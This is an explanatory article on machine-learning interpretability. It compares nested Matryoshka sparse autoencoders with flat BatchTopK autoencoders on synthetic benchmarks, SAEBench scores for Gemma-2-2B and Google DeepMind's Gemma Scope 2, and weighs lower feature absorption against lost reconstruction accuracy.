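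To revive dead latents, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the separate auxiliary loss for each prefix mentioned earlier:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux},m}=\min\!\left(\frac{n_m}{384},\,1\right)\left\|\hat e_m-(x-\hat x_m)\right\|^2$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of dead latents that are in prefix $m$ but not in the prefix before it, $\hat e_m$ is the output of the strongest of these latents, and $x-\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction error of prefix $m$.

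The scaling factor weakens this loss for the first prefix, where it may matter most. That prefix has only 128 latents, so its factor can't exceed one third even if all of them are dead. If 13 were dead, about a tenth of the prefix, the factor would be 0.03.

The new loss reduced the number of dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, but these SAEs still explained 1.3 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 25, and 1.9 points less at 20. Dead latents and the need to keep parents active would both widen the gap at lower L0, so these figures can't separate the two causes. A BatchTopK SAE with the same number of working latents would be a better comparison.

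Sorting the latents by how often they fire may help more. In the Claude experiment, training regularly re-sorted them this way before applying the nested loss. Dead latents moved to the last group, where they could learn rare features without having to fit into an early prefix. A later latent that learned a common feature could also move forward instead of unlearning it. Chanin considered this change almost certain to help on language models but had not yet shown that it did.

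### How far the results apply to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a minimum test. Every feature in it is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a type of SAE that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where some concepts may not be single directions. The failure of matching pursuit is therefore worth taking seriously. The success of Matryoshka SAEs is much weaker evidence that they will succeed on language models, because the benchmark suits them in several ways.

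Hierarchy dominates even more than the total of 10,880 features in trees suggests. All 5,504 features outside the trees rank below the 4,096 most common, so nearly every feature that these SAEs can be expected to learn has a parent, children or both. The frequency ranking also follows the levels of the trees, which is the order that nested prefixes encourage. The first prefix has exactly 128 latents, one for each root, whereas nobody knows the equivalent number for a language model.

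Most parent features almost always appear with one of their children. A flat SAE can then drop the parent's latent and use each child's latent to write both the child's direction and the parent's, with no loss in reconstruction. Many real features probably behave this way too, but a broad one such as "noun" has thousands of children. The parents here have only four, which makes absorption easy for a flat SAE to learn.

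The SAEs' narrowness, by contrast, doesn't clearly favor nesting. It causes hedging in every type of SAE, and the short prefixes in Matryoshka SAEs cause more. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best MCC at an L0 of 25, so on this data the benefit from less absorption was evidently larger than the harm from extra hedging.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap between features, the strength and structure of the correlations, the firing rates and the variation in feature strength. They report that Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead in feature recovery throughout, although standard L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely. None of these experiments removed the hierarchy. Only one changed it, giving each parent two children and making the trees six levels deep below the root, which put 16,256 of the 16,384 features in trees. The variants in Chanin's audit, with different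 firing rates or more variable strengths, also kept the trees.

The missing experiment is to train five Matryoshka and five BatchTopK SAEs on data without trees. The benchmark's software lets users change the hierarchy settings, and the training would take under four hours on a single GPU, since each SAE takes at most about 20 minutes. If the features were also independent, neither absorption nor hedging should occur, and the two types of SAE should recover them about equally well. If the features were correlated but not hierarchical, Matryoshka SAEs might do worse, because their short prefixes would cause hedging and there would be little absorption to prevent.

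## SAEBench and Gemma Scope 2: what the lost reconstruction buys

The hierarchy built into *SynthSAEBench* favors nesting, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs also needs evidence from language models. Most of that evidence comes from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where nesting reduced variance explained by about two points at an L0 of 40. The same SAEs also have scores for absorption, probing and concept removal. Google DeepMind later used nested training for a much larger collection, Gemma Scope 2, but published no flat SAEs for comparison.

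### Gains on Gemma-2-2B

Nesting had its largest effect on absorption. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. SAEBench counts an extra latent only if it raises a probe's F1 by more than 0.03, so the second and third latents each carried information the first lacked.

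In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, for example, one latent in a flat SAE with 300 latents fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name had absorbed it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its general latent for female names still fired on both names.

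Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of SAEBench's eight metrics at L0 values between 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL (the attribute-editing test). They led other SAE types by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Their lead on sparse probing was much smaller, although they beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 that Bussmann and colleagues tested.

Bussmann and colleagues also measured how similar each latent's decoder direction was to its closest match among the other latents. On average, this similarity was considerably lower in Matryoshka SAEs. They then trained meta-SAEs, small SAEs that rebuild another SAE's decoder directions from shared components. For SAEs with 36,864 latents, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones.

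Less absorption would produce this result. If a flat SAE's comma and full-stop latents each combine the punctuation direction with their own, their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With a separate punctuation latent, they can be perpendicular. But low overlap doesn't rule out hedging. The hedging parent in the one-latent toy model has a similarity of only 0.29 with its child, so a dictionary could score better by replacing the larger overlap from absorption with the smaller one from hedging. Some true features presumably overlap too, in which case the dictionary with the lowest score isn't the most accurate.

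Nesting helps most in wide dictionaries, where its reconstruction gap is also most visible. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every type of SAE, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR generally improved with width in Matryoshka SAEs and got worse in most others, and varying the number of removed latents didn't change this.

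### Where nesting made no difference

Automated interpretability scores were about the same for Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. But the test samples 1,000 latents from the whole dictionary, so only about 31 would come from the first prefix of 2,048 latents and more than half would come from the last group. The test can therefore hardly detect a change in the general latents, where nesting should matter most.

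Matryoshka SAEs didn't lead on unlearning either, and nesting brought no clear benefit there. The test involves clamping selected latents to negative values and checking whether this removes the model's knowledge of hazardous biology while preserving its other knowledge. The evidence is limited because Gemma-2-2B performed well enough to be tested on only one of the available question sets, but unlearning is closer to a practical removal task than SCR or TPP.

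The gains also depend on the model. On Pythia-160M, the SCR advantage disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. The chess model showed no gain either, even in how well single latents matched known board features, and it did slightly worse at high L0.

At high L0, nesting may not be the best way to get clean detectors, even on Gemma-2-2B. ReLU SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 above 200 scored highest on probing with a single latent. But those SAEs reconstruct poorly for their L0, and anyone interpreting them has to deal with hundreds of active latents per token.

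### How far to trust the scores

The drop in absorption is well established. Matryoshka SAEs also scored well on absorption in the ten-seed balancing experiment and on GPT-2 small. But Bussmann and colleagues designed the nested loss to reduce absorption, so a good score shows that the loss works as intended, not that the dictionary is better in other ways.

First letters are also a favorable test, because each letter is common enough that its latent probably belongs in the first prefix, where every loss term protects it. A parent and child that both enter in the last group of 34,816 latents don't have this protection, and SAEBench doesn't test such pairs.

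The flat SAE's score near 0.5 needn't mean that the letter's main latent is inactive on half the words. In SAEBench's published settings, any other latent that adds to the letter's direction can count as absorbing, however little it adds. The same rule applies to both types of SAE, so it can't easily explain a tenfold difference between their scores.

Noise is a bigger concern for the other metrics. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same flat Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be to count as different with 95% confidence.

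| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds include only the noise from rerunning a benchmark. Retraining the SAE with another seed would add more, but Bussmann and colleagues trained only one SAE per setting. Their sparse probing result is somewhat more convincing because it was consistent across five comparisons. If the two SAE types were equally good and the comparisons were independent, one type or the other would win all five about 6% of the time.

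Chanin also trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs side by side, and the 113-dataset probing test distinguished the SAEs throughout training. Differences among Matryoshka SAEs were much harder to detect: with four variants and three seeds each, only seven of 34 metrics reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. SAEBench can therefore show that nesting matters, but it is poorly suited to choosing the number of prefixes or the weights.

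Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's latents match the model's features.

Several of the tests also don't measure the reconstruction accuracy lost to nesting. Sparse probing uses only how strongly the latents activate. In SCR and TPP, the experimenter removes some latents and then normally adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, which restores whatever the SAE missed. A Matryoshka SAE can therefore score well on all three despite its larger error.

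RAVEL is an exception, because Karvonen and colleagues left out the reconstruction error after finding that including it lowered the scores. The model therefore has to continue from the edited reconstruction alone. This makes the Matryoshka SAEs' lead on RAVEL the best evidence that cleaner latents can outweigh a larger error in an intervention. The result covers only edits to a single token. A trained mask also chose the latents, so the result doesn't show that a person could find the right ones by reading them.

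### Comparing at equal reconstruction

Equal L0 doesn't mean equal reconstruction, and a user could give the Matryoshka SAE more active latents to make up the difference. A rough estimate of how many is possible from a flat Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at the same layer. In Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, raising that SAE's L0 from 42.0 to 81.5 cuts the unexplained variance from 24.5% to 20.6%, or about 4.1 points per doubling of L0. Closing a gap of two points would then take

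$$40\times 2^{\,2/4.1}\approx 56$$

active latents per token, 40% more than the flat SAE. The true gap could be anywhere from one to three points, which gives a range of 47 to 67. The slope comes from a narrower, flat SAE of another type, so the estimate is only a guide. The published scores for *SynthSAEBench* give a similar answer. Between L0 values of 20 and 25, the Matryoshka SAEs gained 0.9 points, and at that rate they would need 30–40% more active latents to catch up with BatchTopK at 25.

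The extra active latents would add little computation, since the encoder has to evaluate every latent anyway. But a person reading them would have to interpret 56 latents on an average token instead of 40. Absorption should decrease, because Karvonen and colleagues found that it falls as L0 rises. Automated interpretability might get slightly worse, since lower L0 often helps there.

Lowering the BatchTopK SAE's L0 would also match the two SAEs on reconstruction. By the same slope, it would explain 70% of the variance at an L0 of about 28, as the Matryoshka SAE does at 40. Its absorption should then be even worse than 0.49, so matching reconstruction this way would probably widen the absorption gap. The flat SAE's advantage would be describing each token with about 12 fewer latents. Nobody has published scores for such a pair.

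### Supervised probes as the other baseline

A Matryoshka SAE's advantage over a flat SAE matters less if both do worse than a simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with logistic regression on the model's activations. The SAE probes did worse when training data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. A dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help in those conditions. On *SynthSAEBench*, supervised probes also detected features better than the original Matryoshka SAEs did.

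Chanin's paper cites a similar result for steering. Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAEs worked less well than either prompting or steering along the difference between two average activations.

These results lower the value of a better sparse-probing score, because someone with labelled examples of a concept is usually better off training a supervised probe. Nesting can still be worthwhile, since an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to label. The score is still useful, mainly as a sign of how well an SAE would serve someone without labels.

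### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. The SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. The collection also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

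Google DeepMind explains its use of the nested loss in two posts. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, by the team that built the collection, mentions "a version of Matryoshka loss" and its documented effect on absorption. The official release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), adds that the technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. Neither post reports a measurement of these benefits.

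The technical paper, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, doesn't give the prefix sizes or their weights, so nobody can tell from it how strongly the loss protects early latents or how much they should hedge. It does describe the other penalties. The SAEs are of the JumpReLU type, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, and training adds a penalty for missing the target L0:

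$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\bigl(\|f(x)\|_0-L^\star\bigr)^2$$

Here $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active latents, $L^\star$ is the target and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is flat at the target, so turning off one latent barely changes it. As with a BatchTopK quota, absorption lowers the loss mainly by letting another latent activate.

A second penalty discourages latents that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues could set it high enough to eliminate every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They found that rarer latents tend to be easier to interpret, but the penalty counteracts nesting for the broadest features. If nouns made up 20% of tokens, a latent limited to 10% would have to miss at least half of them. This would look much like absorption or feature splitting, and changing the prefixes could not prevent it.

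McDougall and colleagues report fidelity as curves of unexplained variance and of the increase in the language model's loss, measured on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Wider SAEs and higher L0 gave better reconstruction without much effect on interpretability. They didn't train flat SAEs for comparison, and the first Gemma Scope can't serve as a baseline because it used different models and penalties. Gemma Scope 2 therefore shows that an experienced team considered the trade worth making, but it doesn't measure how much reconstruction was lost or what was gained in return. The paper lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

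The paper reports one check on the nested loss. In SAEs for the one-billion-parameter model, early latents fired much more often than late ones, although not in strict order of frequency. Nesting should produce this pattern, but the check can't show whether the early latents have gaps or mix features.

McDougall and colleagues also used the ordering itself to save training time, building SAEs that span several layers by combining prefixes from single-layer ones. Their first attempt produced many duplicates, because general concepts had latents at several layers. They solved this by skipping any latent too similar to one already chosen from an earlier layer. A flat dictionary has no prefix to take, so it would need some other ranking, such as the mean squared activation that Peter and Søgaard used for pruning.

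For a few SAEs, Gemma Scope 2 added a short final phase of training that also penalises changes in the language model's predictions. This could recover some of the downstream performance lost to nesting. The published objective includes the reconstruction error, but it is unclear whether that still includes the prefix errors. If it doesn't, absorption could start to return during this phase.

### What 2026 studies of these SAEs found

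Two later studies are relevant to this trade-off, though neither set out to measure it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests whether a noun's latents stay active when an adjective is added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel". In 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, typically 20–60% of the noun's original latents switched off.

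The trends were broadly similar across SAE types, so nesting evidently doesn't make the full set of active latents stable. If absorption were the main cause of the lost latents, Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka SAEs should have lost far fewer than flat SAEs. The comparison is loose, because the SAEs differ in much more than their loss function, so there could still be a moderate benefit from nesting.

The study also looked at the encoder responses of lost latents that had been active at earlier layers. On the noun itself, about 80% of these latents had a response close to zero rather than strongly negative. Full absorption would produce this, as in the punctuation example, where the encoder direction $p-c$ gives exactly zero on a comma. But a latent that had simply become less relevant would also respond near zero, so the finding is compatible with absorption but not good evidence for it.

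In many language models, a few very large coordinates put much of the activations' variance along one direction. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which raises variance explained even if they capture the rest badly. Delisle and Tan found that for Gemma Scope 2, the share of variance left unexplained outside this direction was about 2.1 times the overall share. At that ratio, an SAE that misses 20% of the total variance would miss about 42% of the variance outside this direction. A two-point gap between a nested and a flat SAE would grow to about four points, provided both reconstruct the dominant direction equally well.

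The correction can't be as large for the main Gemma-2-2B comparison. Delisle and Tan measured 78% of that model's variance along the top direction. If the same were true of Bussmann and colleagues' data, an SAE that captured only this direction would explain more variance than the 70% and 72% they report, so the direction must have had a smaller share there. This may be because SAEBench leaves out special tokens, such as the one that starts each sequence, where huge activations often occur.

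### Which uses need clean latents and which need small error

The same SAE can be a good choice for one task and a poor one for another, depending on whether the task uses individual latents or the whole reconstruction.

| Use | What matters most | What the evidence favors |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring which concepts a model represents | General latents without gaps | Matryoshka |
| Detecting a concept with labelled examples | Accuracy | A supervised probe |
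| Removing a concept | One complete latent per concept, with a clean decoder direction | Matryoshka, with caution about early latents |
| Steering | A clean decoder direction | Simpler methods than SAEs |
| Replacing the model's activations | Small error | Flat, mainly at an L0 below 100 |
| Tracing circuits | Small error, then clean latents | Probably flat, but untested |

Removing a concept does not depend much on how well the SAE reconstructs the full activation, because a researcher can subtract the chosen latents' contributions and keep the part of the activation that the SAE missed, as SCR and TPP do. Having one latent per concept is an advantage here, since removing one of three latents that share a concept leaves most of the concept behind. The main risk is hedging in early latents, which the absorption rate does not measure.

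Replacing activations, by contrast, requires accurate reconstruction, because the rest of the model receives only the reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues warn that the trade-off may be a problem for applications that need this precision. The damage at one layer is small. By the earlier estimate, losing two points of explained variance raises cross-entropy loss by about 0.009. Replacing activations at ten layers would raise the loss by about 0.09 if the increases added up, which is a rise of about 9% in perplexity, and errors from early layers could also disturb later ones.

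Circuit tracing tracks how latents at one layer influence latents at later layers and the model's output. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is either missing from the resulting graph or appears in it as an uninterpretable error term. Nesting increases this unreconstructed part and also adds nodes to the graph, since a comma activates both a punctuation latent and a comma latent.

But absorption harms circuits in another way. Suppose a later layer uses "punctuation" to decide where a clause ends. With a flat SAE, the graph for one sentence might trace this decision to a comma latent and the graph for another to a full-stop latent, so a researcher could miss that both sentences use the same mechanism. A Matryoshka SAE would show the punctuation latent in both graphs. Whether that is worth a larger error term depends on how much of the model's behaviour the error accounts for, and no published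 study has compared circuits from Matryoshka and flat SAEs.

Google DeepMind likewise recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30–60 for finding features and steering, and transcoders for circuits. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* also recommends a medium L0 for most tasks. In much of the 30–60 range on Gemma-2-2B, nesting helped most with absorption but still visibly increased downstream loss.
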